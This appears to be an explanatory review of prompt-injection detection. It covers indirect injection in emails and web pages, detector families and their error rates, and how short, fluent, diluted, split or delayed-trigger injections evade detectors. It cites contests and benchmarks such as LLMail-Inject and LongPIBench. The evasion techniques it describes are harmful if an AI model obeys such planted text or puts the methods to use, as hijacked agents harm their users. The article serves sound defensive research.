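# How detectable prompt injections are, and how attacks are spread over an agent's steps

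## What is a prompt injection, and what does it mean to detect one?

A prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its user's or operator's. Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products, and companies now build them into assistants that read email, browse the web, edit code and send messages. Anyone who can get such an assistant to read their text, for example by sending an email, can try to steer it. Developers respond with detectors, which score text or actions for signs of an attack. How often a detector catches an attack may depend on the length of the planted text, how much harmless text surrounds it, and whether the attacker put the whole instruction in one place.

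The software developer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), to name a trick that Riley Goodside had posted online the day before. Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to skip the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases in which a program builds a command by joining a visitor's input to its own code, so that any code in the input also runs. Programs can prevent this by sending the command and the input to the database separately. Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked very hard, perhaps impossible, to build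 on their architecture at the time.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define prompt injection formally. An application normally joins an instruction *s* to data *x* and returns the model's output *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where ⊕ means joining two strings end to end. The attacker cannot change *s* but can replace *x* with an altered version *x̃*, and the attack succeeds if *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*) carries out the attacker's task. Their running example is a job applicant who adds a line to a résumé, in white letters on a white background, that tells an automated screener to answer "yes". Sending GPT-4 the instruction and the data in separate fields did not prevent the attack. The simplest version, which only appends the attacker's task to the data, still scored 0.62 on average over 49 pairings of tasks, where 1 means the model did the attacker's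 task perfectly every time.

### How an agent comes to read an attacker's words

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The user sets a task, and the model writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a web search, a file read or an outgoing email. The program carries out the request and adds the tool's output to the model's input. The model then reads the whole input and chooses the next step. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer, and the full sequence of observations and actions is called a run. Some agents also have persistent memory, which means they keep notes or files from one session to the next, so text from Monday's session can appear in Thursday's input.

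For example, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, built an email assistant for a public attack contest. A simulated user asks the assistant to summarise the latest emails. The program fetches them and passes them to the model, which can also call a tool that sends mail. One email comes from a contestant, who tries to make the assistant send a certain word to a certain address. One successful submission reads like a note from a harried colleague, with no code and no order to ignore anything. The writer asks whether the recipient has sent the confirmation they talked about, mentions that the boss is angry, refers vaguely to a handy tool the recipient once showed him, and promises pizza and beer as thanks.

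A person who reads that email knows that the request in it comes from an outside sender. The model receives the user's request and the colleague's request as one run of text, and both are polite English sentences that ask for something. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) describe this as a failure of authority, because a model may give weight to words for their form when it should go by their source. Some developers mark the boundary, as Abdelnabi and colleagues did when they wrapped the emails in random delimiters and told the model not to follow anything inside them. But the marks are also text, and the model has to learn to treat them as a boundary.

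Goodside's trick was a direct injection. The attacker was also the user, and the only system at risk was the one he was using. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker never talks to the model but leaves text where the model is likely to retrieve it when handling an unsuspecting user's request. They noted that an attacker can post the text on a web page for a search to find, email it, or trick a user into pasting it. They demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, then a new product, whose browser sidebar picked up instructions from the page on screen even when visitors to the page could not see them. They also described attacks in stages, where a small first injection contains an instruction to fetch a larger one from elsewhere.

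Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and detectors often don't distinguish between them. A jailbreak is an instruction meant to override a model's safety training, usually so that the model will produce something its maker forbids. An indirect injection may contain only instructions for ordinary, permitted tasks, such as having an email assistant send a confirmation email.

### The families of detector

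Statistical filters are the simplest kind. The usual one computes perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w₁* … *wᵢ₋₁*) ),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave each token in light of the ones before it. The filter takes in a text and returns this number, and a high number raises the alarm, on the theory that an inserted instruction spoils the flow of the prose. A variant cuts the text into windows, short stretches that it scores separately, and flags the text if any one of them scores too high. A fluent email about pizza gives either version little to go on.

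Small text classifiers are trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes one that takes English text and returns 0 for benign or 1 for injection. The company reports that it caught 99.74% of the attacks in a test on 20,000 prompts, but the card's other figures imply that it also flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* likewise labels text "benign" or "malicious". It comes in two sizes, of 86 million and 22 million parameters, both small enough to run on every input. Meta's page presents it as a detector of both injections and jailbreaks, but Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) write in *LlamaFirewall* that they trained it to look only for explicit jailbreaking techniques, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions or text that imitates a system's internal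 formatting. It is therefore not designed to catch attacks phrased as ordinary requests.

A judging model is a general language model that a developer prompts to decide whether a text contains an attack. It returns a verdict, often with reasons. Liu and colleagues describe an indirect version called known-answer detection, in which the developer tells the model to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows. If the string is missing from the reply, something in the text has probably diverted the model. Willison doubted in 2022 that judging models would work, because the attack can also manipulate the judge that reads it. He shared an example by Marco Buono in which the suspect text asked the detector to report that nothing was wrong, and it did. The objection still holds in principle, but judges have done well since. In the email contest, the judging model caught 99.4% of attacks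 while the text classifiers caught 60% to 68%, and attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to get past the judge.

Probes use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, instead of a written verdict. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) feed the suspect text to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available Meta model, and take the activations at the last token from one chosen layer. A linear classifier turns these into a probability that the text contains an injected instruction, and a probability of 0.5 or more counts as an attack. They trained the classifier on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with instructions inserted. The method assumes that when a model trained to follow instructions reads one, its activations must reflect that. A test on the version of the same model without instruction training supports this, since no layer worked well there.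 TaskTracker, an earlier probe that the email contest also used, instead compares the activations before and after the model reads the outside text, and looks for a drift away from the user's task. Zou and colleagues concede that their probe may flag harmless text that legitimately contains instructions, and such text is common in office email.

Action monitors check what the agent does. An early, simple version is what Liu and colleagues call response-based detection, which checks whether the output is a valid answer to the user's task. A poem from a spam filter, for example, would fail. AlignmentCheck, which Chennabasappa and colleagues still label experimental, uses a large model to judge whether the agent's reasoning and actions so far still serve the user's goal. In their example, a travel-planning agent reads a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to leak the user's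 chat history. Prompt Guard scans the page first and drops it if it detects an attack. If Prompt Guard misses the attack, the agent may begin to summarise the chat. AlignmentCheck then halts the run before any request leaves the machine, because summarising the chat has nothing to do with planning a trip. The example illustrates the design and does not measure how well it works.

These families differ greatly in speed. Zou and colleagues timed Protect AI's classifier at about 0.012 seconds per input, their own probe at 0.033 seconds, and PromptArmor, which uses a judging model, at just over one second. An agent that reads hundreds of pages in a run incurs the delay on every page.

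### Counting the errors

Most detectors output a score, and the developer picks the threshold at or above which the detector raises an alarm. As an example with invented counts, suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 is run on 1,000 harmless emails and 100 attacks. Suppose also that a separate test, with the detector switched off, has already shown which attacks work on the agent.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
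|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that work on the agent | 26 | 4 | 30 |
| Attacks that fail on the agent | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Harmless emails | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless inputs that the detector flags, here 50 out of 1,000 (5%). The false negative rate is the fraction of attacks that it misses, here 20 out of 100 (20%), so the detection rate is 80%. The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It is 30% without the detector and 4% with it, if flagged emails never reach the agent.

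Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. At 0.9, the same detector might flag only 10 harmless emails but also only 50 attacks. Because harmless text far outnumbers attacks in ordinary use, developers usually fix the false positive rate first and accept whatever detection rate results. Liu and colleagues, for example, score a set of clean records and choose the threshold that flags no more than, say, 1% of them.

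To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so a detector that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average. With four attacks and five harmless inputs, there are twenty ways to pair an attack with a harmless input. If the attack scores higher in eighteen of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.9.

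A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. On a private English test, Chennabasappa and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.987 for the first Prompt Guard and 0.98 for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the first caught 21.2% of attacks and the second 97.5%. This is possible because the AUROC averages over every possible threshold, and the thresholds that keep false positives below 1% can add at most 0.01 to it. Results also depend on the harmless examples in the test. When Akinrele and Gowda tested Protect AI's classifier against harmless prompts deliberately filled with suspicious words, it caught none of the 339 attacks at a 1% false positive rate. On a larger benchmark without such prompts, it did better at the same false positive rate than the models they had chosen for comparison.

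### A missed attack is not yet a successful one

In the invented table, the detector misses 20 attacks, only 4 of which do any harm. It catches 80, but 54 of those would have done no harm anyway. A detector's score is therefore a weaker measure of an agent's safety than it seems, and the email contest shows how much the two can differ.

To win, a contestant's email had to reach the model, escape detection, and make the model call the sending tool with the right contents. In the harder levels, the email reached the model only if a search retrieved it. Abdelnabi and colleagues collected 208,095 distinct prompts. About 29,000 triggered the tool, and about 3,000 of those also went undetected. Contestants faced no penalty for failure and experimented freely, so these proportions do not predict how often a determined attacker would fail. The attacks that the defences detected triggered the tool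 markedly more often than the ones they missed. One plausible explanation is that a blunt command is easy both to follow and to spot, and that disguising it makes the model less likely to follow it.

Zou and colleagues found something similar when they attacked their own probe. They gave an automated attacker full access to the probe and the target model, and had it adjust the injected words so that the probe would give a low score and the model would obey. The probe still missed at most 2% of the results. They suggest that the two goals may contradict each other. However, they ran only 100 rounds of one search method on short texts, and an attacker who searched for longer might achieve both.

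Whether an injection succeeds also depends heavily on the target model. Abdelnabi and colleagues catalogued the techniques behind the contest's successful attacks and used the catalogue to generate 500 new prompts. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. A detector that missed all 500 would have the same false negative rate with either model, but nine times as many attacks would succeed against GPT-5.4-mini. Success can also depend on how well the model performs the injected task. Liu and colleagues' strongest attack, averaged over ten models, scored 0.62 when they compared the output with the correct answer to the injected task, but 0.78 when they compared it with the model's own answer when asked directly. Part of the apparent resistance therefore came from models following the injected instruction but getting the answer wrong.

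### Injected text, host text and adversarial share

The injected text is the words the attacker added, and the host text is the harmless document or tool output around them. If the detector reads an injected text of *m* words together with *h* words of host text, the adversarial share is *m* / (*m* + *h*).

If an attacker adds 20 words to a 120-word email, they make up 14% of the text the detector reads, but the same 20 words added to a 10,000-word report make up only 0.2%. Any detector that scores its input as a whole then has about seventy times less evidence of the injection relative to the rest of the text, even though the agent may be just as likely to act on it.

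An injection's length is easy to confuse with its share of the document. A 20-word injection in a 140-word document has the same share as a 200-word injection in a 1,400-word document, but the second gives a detector ten times as much injected text to examine. An experimenter who lengthens the injection and leaves the rest of the document unchanged increases both length and share, and so cannot tell which one changed the result.

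The share also depends on how much text the detector reads at once. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens, so Meta advises developers to split longer text and scan the pieces in parallel. In a 200-word piece of the long report, the 20 injected words make up 10%. Protect AI's sample code instead cuts the input off at 512 tokens, so an injection after that point never reaches the classifier unless the developer adds a splitting step. It also isn't always obvious where the host text begins. Contestants in the email contest wrote their entire emails, so the share is 100% if a detector reads one such email alone, but 10% if it reads the email together with nine others of the same length.

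A share of this kind presupposes that the whole instruction is in one text. An attacker can instead split it across separate documents or messages, so that each fragment is incomplete on its own. A delayed trigger keeps an instruction inactive until a later event, such as a particular reply from the user. Text that an agent copies into its persistent memory can take effect in a later session, as Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023. An attacker can also steer the agent through a chain of actions, such as opening a file and then sending a message, that look ordinary individually but cause harm together.

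## Are shorter injections harder to detect?

A short injection contains less text for a detector to analyze, so it should be harder to find than a long one in the same document. How much harder depends on how the detector combines evidence and how unusual each injected word looks.

### A detector that averages

Suppose a detector gives every token a suspicion score and averages the scores over the whole text. In harmless text, the scores vary around a normal level with standard deviation *s*. The attacker wrote *m* of the text's *N* tokens, and those tokens score *d* above normal on average.

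The attacker's tokens add *md* to the total score, and therefore *md*/*N* to the average. But the average also varies by chance from one harmless text to the next. The variances of independent scores add up, so the total has variance *Ns*² and standard deviation *s*√*N*, and the average has standard deviation *s*/√*N*. The signal *z* is the rise in the average divided by this chance variation:

*z* = (*md*/*N*) / (*s*/√*N*) = *md* / (*s*√*N*).

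For example, an injection might have 20 tokens, each of which raises the score by one standard deviation (*d* = *s*). In an email of 140 tokens in all, *z* is 20/√140, or about 1.7. In a report of 10,020 tokens, it is about 0.2. If the averages follow a bell curve, and the developer sets the threshold to flag 5% of harmless texts of the same length, the detector catches about 52% of the injections in emails and 7% of those in reports, compared with 5% if it flagged the same share of texts at random.

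The next table keeps 120 tokens of host text and changes only the length of the injection.

| Injected tokens | Signal *z* | Caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.7 | 52% |
| 40 | 3.2 | 94% |

Over this range, halving the injection roughly halves both the signal and the detection rate. If *a* is the adversarial share *m*/*N*, then *z* = (*d*/*s*)√(*am*), so length and share affect the signal equally. At the same share, an injection ten times as long gives a signal about 3.2 (√10) times as strong.

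The tokens' scores are independent in the model, but not in real text. Neighbouring words share a topic and a style, so a harmless document full of odd jargon scores high throughout, and averaging does not cancel that out. Even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of tokens would cut *z* from 1.7 to 1.1 in the email and from 0.2 to 0.02 in the report. The model also has a fixed *d*, which may change when an attacker shortens the injection. A request without pleasantries has fewer tokens, but each may look more suspicious.

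### Perplexity filters and fluent sentences

The perplexity filters of 2023 come close to this model, because the logarithm of perplexity is an average of per-token scores. Each score is the token's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the language model gave that token.

As an invented example, suppose ordinary prose has an average surprise of 3 per token, for a perplexity of *e*³, or about 20. If an attacker takes 120 tokens of this prose and adds 20 tokens of gibberish with an average surprise of 10, the overall average rises to 4 and the perplexity to about 55. With only 5 tokens of gibberish, the perplexity is about 27, so the shorter string is harder to detect. If the attacker instead adds 20 tokens of fluent English with an average surprise of 3.2, the perplexity is about 21, and even 200 tokens would raise it only to about 23. For fluent text *d* is close to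 zero, so making the injection longer hardly helps the filter.

Measured perplexities show the same contrast. *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared several automated ways of writing attacks on vision-language models, which take an image along with text. Four methods produced prompts with perplexities just above 3,000, and four others produced prompts with perplexities between 25 and 41. With a perplexity filter, the high-perplexity attacks succeeded in 6% to 10% of attempts and the low-perplexity ones in 30% to 43%.

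Researchers first proposed perplexity filters as a defense against jailbreaks, and Liu and colleagues adapted them to prompt injection. They computed perplexity with Llama-2-13b-chat, an open Meta model, and set the threshold to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%. Depending on the user's task, the filter missed 77% to 100% of attacks, and the windowed version missed 40% to 99%. The attacks were in ordinary English, so the altered text still had a low perplexity.

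By 2026, detectors worked differently. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes three as the most widely deployed: Prompt Guard 2, the PIShield probe, and PIGuard, a text classifier whose developers tried to stop it from flagging harmless text just because it contains suspicious words. All three learn from labelled examples of attacks, so they can still flag a fluent sentence if it resembles the attacks in their training data.

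The averaging model only roughly describes such detectors, because they do not add up fixed scores for separate words. A classifier can learn to flag a text because of a single phrase, so a short, blunt order to disregard earlier instructions may be easier to detect than a long, polite request for the same thing. Shortening an injection helps the attacker only if the remaining words are no more conspicuous than the ones removed.

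### How short an instruction can be

An attacker can only shorten an injection so far, because they have to tell the model what to do. The minimum length depends on how much the application already supplies. In Liu and colleagues' résumé example, the hiring manager's software has already asked a yes-or-no question, so the applicant only has to supply the answer, and the injected task is two words long. An attacker who wants an email assistant to forward a message must at least identify the message and give an address, and a delayed trigger also requires a condition.

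Extra words can also make an attack work better. Liu and colleagues added line breaks to their plainest attack, along with about seven words meant to make the model treat its original task as finished. The attack's score rose from 0.62 to about 0.75 on GPT-4, and from 0.62 to 0.71 on PaLM 2, a Google model. Seven words add little length, so their content probably mattered more than their number. Classifiers also learn to recognise words of this sort.

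Those models date from 2023, and developers have since trained models to resist injections. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on newer models. The researchers gave models an ordinary task, such as translating a document or listing the universities it mentions, and inserted a question into the document. A model failed the test if its output contained the answer to the question, since the user had asked only for the translation or the list. One sample question, about which US state a university is in, is six words long.

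Over 1,168 test cases, Claude Opus 4.6 answered the inserted question 14.8% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 36.6%, GPT-5.4 Mini 38.4% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model, 52.2%. A very short text can therefore divert a recent model. But answering a factual question is a modest diversion, because the model already knows the answer and needs no address, file name or tool. Some of the questions were also surrounded by persuasive phrases, and the researchers varied the phrasing and position of the questions without testing length separately. The results do not show how many words it takes to make an agent send a file to a stranger.

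If a task does need about 20 tokens, the averaging model implies a minimum signal for a given host text. The attacker can get below that minimum only by making each token look more ordinary, which lowers *d*.

### Measurements of length and detection

Zeng and colleagues measured the effects of both length and fluency on detection. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a prompt template online with extra text at the end. When users combine the template with their own images, the extra text makes the model give a reply that the attacker chose in advance. The researchers measured how often Protect AI's classifier flagged these prompts for different lengths of added text, with and without a component of the attack that favours predictable wording. The detection rate fell when the added text was shorter and also when its wording was more predictable.

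This agrees with the averaging model, in which length determines *m* and fluency reduces *d*. But it is limited evidence about injections in emails and web pages, because the experiment used vision-language models and a search algorithm wrote the added text. Even with the component that favours predictable wording, the prompts had a perplexity of about 865, far above the 25 to 41 of the readable attacks, so even the more fluent prompts were rather strange. The researchers show the detection rates only in a graph and do not state how often the classifier flagged harmless prompts. They also do not report how often the attack succeeded at each length, so some of the shortest texts may have escaped detection but failed to steer the model.

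Szczepaniak and colleagues offer another partial comparison. They wrote each malicious goal both as a direct command and as a command with a delayed trigger, which is longer because it has to state the condition. They placed both kinds in the middle of harmless documents and ran the detectors as released. PIGuard caught 47% of the conditional commands and 24% of the direct ones. The researchers suggest that the extra clause makes an injection "long and syntactically distinctive" enough for a classifier to pick out.

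Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A conditional sentence also has a different structure, and PIGuard's training data may have contained more text with that structure. When Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained PIGuard on examples of both versions, it caught about 94% of each, although the conditional versions were still longer. They conclude that the original gap came from the training data. PIShield caught 78% of both versions to begin with, but it also flagged 48% of the harmless documents, so its equal detection rates are not much evidence that it can tell an attack from harmless text.

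A limited literature search found no controlled test of how length affects the detection of injections in the text that agents read. Such a test would use a fixed set of host documents and goals, write each goal at several lengths in a similar style, and measure both detection and attack success at the same false positive rate. Researchers more often vary the surroundings. *LongPIBench* (2026), for example, varies the document's template and the position of the injection. The claim that shorter injections are harder to detect therefore rests mainly on the averaging argument and on Zeng and colleagues' graph.

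### When a test makes short attacks look easy

A badly matched test set can make shorter injections look easier to detect. In an early version of their test set, Szczepaniak and colleagues used injected sentences with no surrounding text as the attacks, with a median length of roughly 20 words. The harmless examples were whole documents with a median of roughly 120 words. A classifier could get a nearly perfect score by labelling short texts as attacks and long texts as harmless.

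Such a classifier has learned nothing about injections. It would flag a two-line thank-you note and miss an instruction in the middle of a long report. Its score would also suggest that short injections are very easy to detect, even though the test didn't require finding them inside other text. Probes can also learn to rely on length, or on position.

The researchers changed the test set so that each attack was a harmless document with the injected sentence at its midpoint. The harmless examples were unmodified documents from the same eight collections, which include company emails, Wikipedia articles and chat data. The injected sentence makes an attack document about 20 words longer, but document lengths vary so much that this should be of little help in detecting attacks.

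Short injections were much harder to find under these conditions. At a false positive rate of 1%, Prompt Guard 2 as released caught 52.7% of the attacks with delayed triggers, PIGuard caught 40.5% and PIShield caught 13.4%. The averaging model with *d* = *s* predicts a detection rate in the same range, about 26% for 20 injected tokens in a text of 140, but *d* = *s* was an arbitrary choice and these detectors do not work by averaging.

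Szczepaniak and colleagues also tested their own detector, DeFuse, both ways, using attacks built from phrases that were absent from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.9999 on bare payloads and 0.9767 when the attacks were placed inside 100-word documents. A harmless text therefore outscored an attack in about one pair in 10,000 with bare payloads and about one pair in 43 with the documents. The researchers warn against treating the first figure as a forecast of how well DeFuse would work in use, because a score so close to 1 could come from either recognising the attack or using a shortcut. The difference between the two figures can't be attributed to length alone. Adding host text removed the length cue, but it also gave the detector harmless words to confuse with the attack, and DeFuse scored the documents in 15-word windows but the bare payloads whole.

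## Does surrounding harmless text hide an injection?

Harmless text around an injection usually makes it harder to find, but how much harder depends on the detector and the kind of surrounding text. In the averaging model, making the document a hundred times as long cuts the injection's signal to a tenth. Testing this means changing the surrounding text while keeping the injection the same.

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested DeFuse this way. They cut a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails into slices of seven lengths, from 20 to 2,000 words. At each length they kept 500 slices as harmless examples and put an injection in the middle of 500 others. The AUROC fell only from 1.0000 at 20 words to 0.9978 at 2,000. With the threshold just high enough to flag no harmless slice, DeFuse still caught at least 95.4% of the attacks at every length.

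Longer text had a larger effect on the attacks that were hardest to detect. To catch all 500 attacks, the researchers had to accept a false positive rate of 0.2% at 20 words and 29.6% at 2,000. This rate is erratic because it depends on the single lowest-scoring attack at each length, and it dipped to 5.6% at 500 words for no known reason. DeFuse keeps only the highest score among its 15-word windows, so extra text cannot lower the score a suspicious phrase produces. A detector that scores the document as a whole could lose much more accuracy.

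### Dilution in harmful-content filters

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) most clearly separates the effect of a text's length from the effect of how much of it is unsafe, though it studies a related task. It tested fifteen guardrails, which are models that screen text for harmful content such as toxic language or dangerous requests. Each unsafe passage was placed in harmless Wikipedia text, and the total length varied from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the guardrails caught 76% of the unsafe passages at 256 words and 25% at 32,768. Their accuracy on safe passages hardly changed.

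In that test, the unsafe passage's share of the text shrank as the text grew, so either the smaller share or the greater length could have caused the drop in detection. To separate the two, the researchers repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the whole text. The detection rate then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss in the original test came from dilution. The averaging model can't explain the remaining 17-point drop, because under that model, more unsafe text at the same share should be easier to detect. The researchers suggest that some guardrails perform worse on long inputs, whatever share of the text is unsafe, for example because the text exceeds the length they can process.

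Chen and colleagues also measured attention in six of the guardrails. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, and they measured it where the guardrail produces its verdict. As the text grew 128-fold, the attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of only three to five. It would have fallen far more if the guardrails had weighted all tokens equally. The guardrails therefore picked out the passage to some extent, but not well enough to keep their verdicts stable.

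Injections may not behave the same way. A passage about a dangerous subject stands out from an encyclopedia article because of its topic, but an injection asking for a good rating of a research paper can share most of its vocabulary with the paper.

### Nine detectors on long documents

*LongPIBench* tests injection detectors on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. It covers four tasks: reviewing a research paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread and drafting a reply. GPT-5 wrote 100 synthetic documents for each task, in stages to keep them coherent. The attacker wants a high rating for the paper, a place on the shortlist, approval of the code, or a link of their choice in the email summary.

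The attack in the detector tests impersonates someone with authority, such as the organisers of the conference that will publish the paper. The version for paper reviews has about 130 words, compared with 11 for the simplest attack in the benchmark, but this is only about 1.3% of a 10,000-word paper.

Most of the detectors either missed every attack or flagged many harmless documents. Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier and a detector based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, flagged no documents on any of the four tasks, so they missed every attack. The known-answer method and a classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model, flagged every document, harmless or not. DataSentinel, a trained version of the known-answer method, flagged 54% to 100% of the harmless documents and missed at most 14% of the attacks. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% to 95% of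 the harmless documents and missed at most 5% of the attacks.

One plausible reason for the known-answer results is that a small model may fail to repeat the secret string after thousands of words of a paper, even if the paper contains no injection.

The remaining detectors did better. The PIShield probe flagged no harmless documents and missed 13% of the attacks in code, 34% in papers, 45% in résumés and 85% in emails. The first Prompt Guard flagged at most 4% of the harmless documents but missed 37% to 98% of the attacks. Attention Tracker, which looks for changes in a model's attention, flagged 23% to 43% of the harmless documents and missed at most 21% of the attacks. The pattern was similar when the researchers repeated the tests on real documents, including rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron.

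These results show that the detectors did badly on long documents, but they don't show how much of the failure came from length. The main comparison did not test short versions of the same documents, and it reports each detector's errors at only one threshold. PIShield flagged none of the harmless documents here but 48% of the much shorter ones in Szczepaniak and colleagues' test, so its errors also depend on the kind of document.

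Truncated input may also explain the DeBERTa result. The benchmark's standard attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without a defence match those for injections at the end of the document, which suggests that injections were usually placed there. The researchers do not state whether they kept the 512-token cut-off from Protect AI's sample code, but if they did, the classifier never received most of the injections.

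### Attack success in longer documents

*LongPIBench* also includes a test that varies the amount of host text while using the same paper, attack and model. The model receives either the abstract, the abstract with two randomly chosen sections, or the full paper. The instructions change only to ask for a judgement based on the sections supplied. The test measures attack success rates, not detection rates.

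| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Abstract and two sections | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Full paper | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Without a defence, the attack nearly always worked, so longer text could hardly raise its success rate. The large increases were against the two defences that had worked on short text. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to ignore injected instructions. The attack's success rate against it rose from 0.00 on short text to 0.78 on full papers, which can't be a failure of detection because the model contains no detector. For the other defence, DataSentinel first flags a document, then PromptLocate tries to find and delete the injected words. DataSentinel flagged every attacked paper in the main test, so PromptLocate's failures on full papers probably came from deleting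 the wrong words or too few of them.

The last row may contain the wrong values. All seven, including those for four defences not shown here, equal the averages over all four tasks in the benchmark's main table of defences. In that table, the values for paper reviews alone are 0.56 for PromptLocate and 1.00 for MetaSecAlign 8B. If the averages were entered in the row by mistake, the real increases were larger than those reported.

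The researchers do not identify the cause, but they suggest that extra text may weaken the signal a defence relies on, or may alter the influence of the trusted and injected instructions by changing their positions. Position matters in some tasks. Without a defence, attacks on code reviews succeeded 53% of the time when placed on the first line and 87% when placed on the last.

A larger paired test suggests that long documents can also weaken the defender's own words. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to expand the texts in 694 question-answering cases from a few hundred words at most to about 4,000 words on the same topic, keeping the question and the sentence that answers it unchanged. Without a defence, average attack success over five kinds of attack changed little, rising from 70% to 76% on Llama-3.1-70B and staying within about three points on two other models.

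Then they reminded the model, before the document, not to follow any instructions in it. With the reminder, attacks on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 43% of the time for the short texts and 81% for the long ones. Repeating the user's question after the document worked about equally well at both lengths, with attacks succeeding 29% and 25% of the time. Phan and colleagues say that long documents dilute the reminder. Distance would also explain the results, since a longer document moves the reminder further from the model's answer but leaves the repeated question right before the answer.

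Longer text did not defeat every filter in their test. A trained detector that removes injected instructions kept attack success at 0% for both lengths. With that detector, however, the models answered only 4% to 26% of the users' questions correctly under an attack that shifts topic gradually, as in a conversation. With a filter that removes passages unlike the rest of the text, attack success on Llama-3.1-70B rose from 52% to 81% when the documents were long, but it changed little on the other two models.

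The researchers' own filter, MINE, keeps only the passages most relevant to the user's question. It held average attack success below 2% in both short and long texts. They then simulated an attacker who knew how the filter worked and planted two injections that matched the document's topic. On Llama-3.1-70B, this attack succeeded 5% of the time in short texts and 23% in long ones. Some of the increase may be because the filter kept 40 passages from a long text but only 5 from a short one, which left more places for an injection to remain.

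### Coherent text and meaningless padding

Under the averaging model, any 100 harmless words should hide an injection about as well as any other 100. Biswas (2026) found in *Confidently Wrong* that this was false for Protect AI's classifier.

The study first compared instructions on their own and inside documents. Some had harmful wording, such as scams, and others were worded harmlessly but would still change the model's behaviour, for example by making it answer in another language. Protect AI's classifier scores text on a scale where 1 means certainly an attack. It gave harmlessly worded instructions an average of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. The average for harmfully worded instructions fell from 0.226 to 0.086. An instruction becomes an indirect injection only when someone places it in a document, so the scores should have risen instead of falling.

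Putting an instruction in a document also makes the input longer, and the extra length alone might have lowered the score. To check, Biswas surrounded the same harmlessly worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either coherent, harmless text or neutral padding. The two versions were the same length at each step, so the same share of each was adversarial. At 600 characters, roughly 100 words, the average score was 0.007 with coherent text and 0.600 with padding.

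The padding raised the score slightly above that of a bare instruction, while the coherent text reduced it almost to zero, so length or share alone cannot explain the drop. A detector that averages token scores could produce both results only if the padding's tokens scored as more suspicious than the instruction's. That is possible, because a classifier might give meaningless filler a high score, and Biswas reports no score for the padding by itself. The alternative is that the classifier scores the same words differently depending on the surrounding text. In that case the averaging model is wrong, because it assumes that a token's score does not depend on its neighbours.

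The coherent version is the realistic one for an attacker, since emails, reports and web pages consist mostly of coherent text. But coherent text does not always get a low score. In a separate test at a very low threshold, the same classifier flagged about 40% of harmless host documents. Biswas describes the experiments on surrounding text as exploratory. They need repeating with other kinds of documents and with texts much longer than 600 characters.

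Prompt Guard 2 gave the harmlessly worded instructions scores near zero at every length and with both kinds of filler. Its larger version had scored them at 0.001 on their own and 0.005 in documents. The classifier already did not treat them as attacks, so surrounding text could hardly lower their scores further.

### Why the Prompt Guard 2 results seem to conflict

In *LongPIBench*, by contrast, Prompt Guard 2 flagged nearly all the attacks and 41% to 95% of the harmless documents. Part of the difference comes from the wording of the attacks, because Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect only explicit attempts to override instructions. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the developers dropped a separate label for injections as "too broad to be useful". A harmlessly worded request to translate a reply is therefore outside the classifier's scope. The benchmark's attack,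 in which the attacker claims authority and demands obedience, is much closer to what the classifier is designed to detect.

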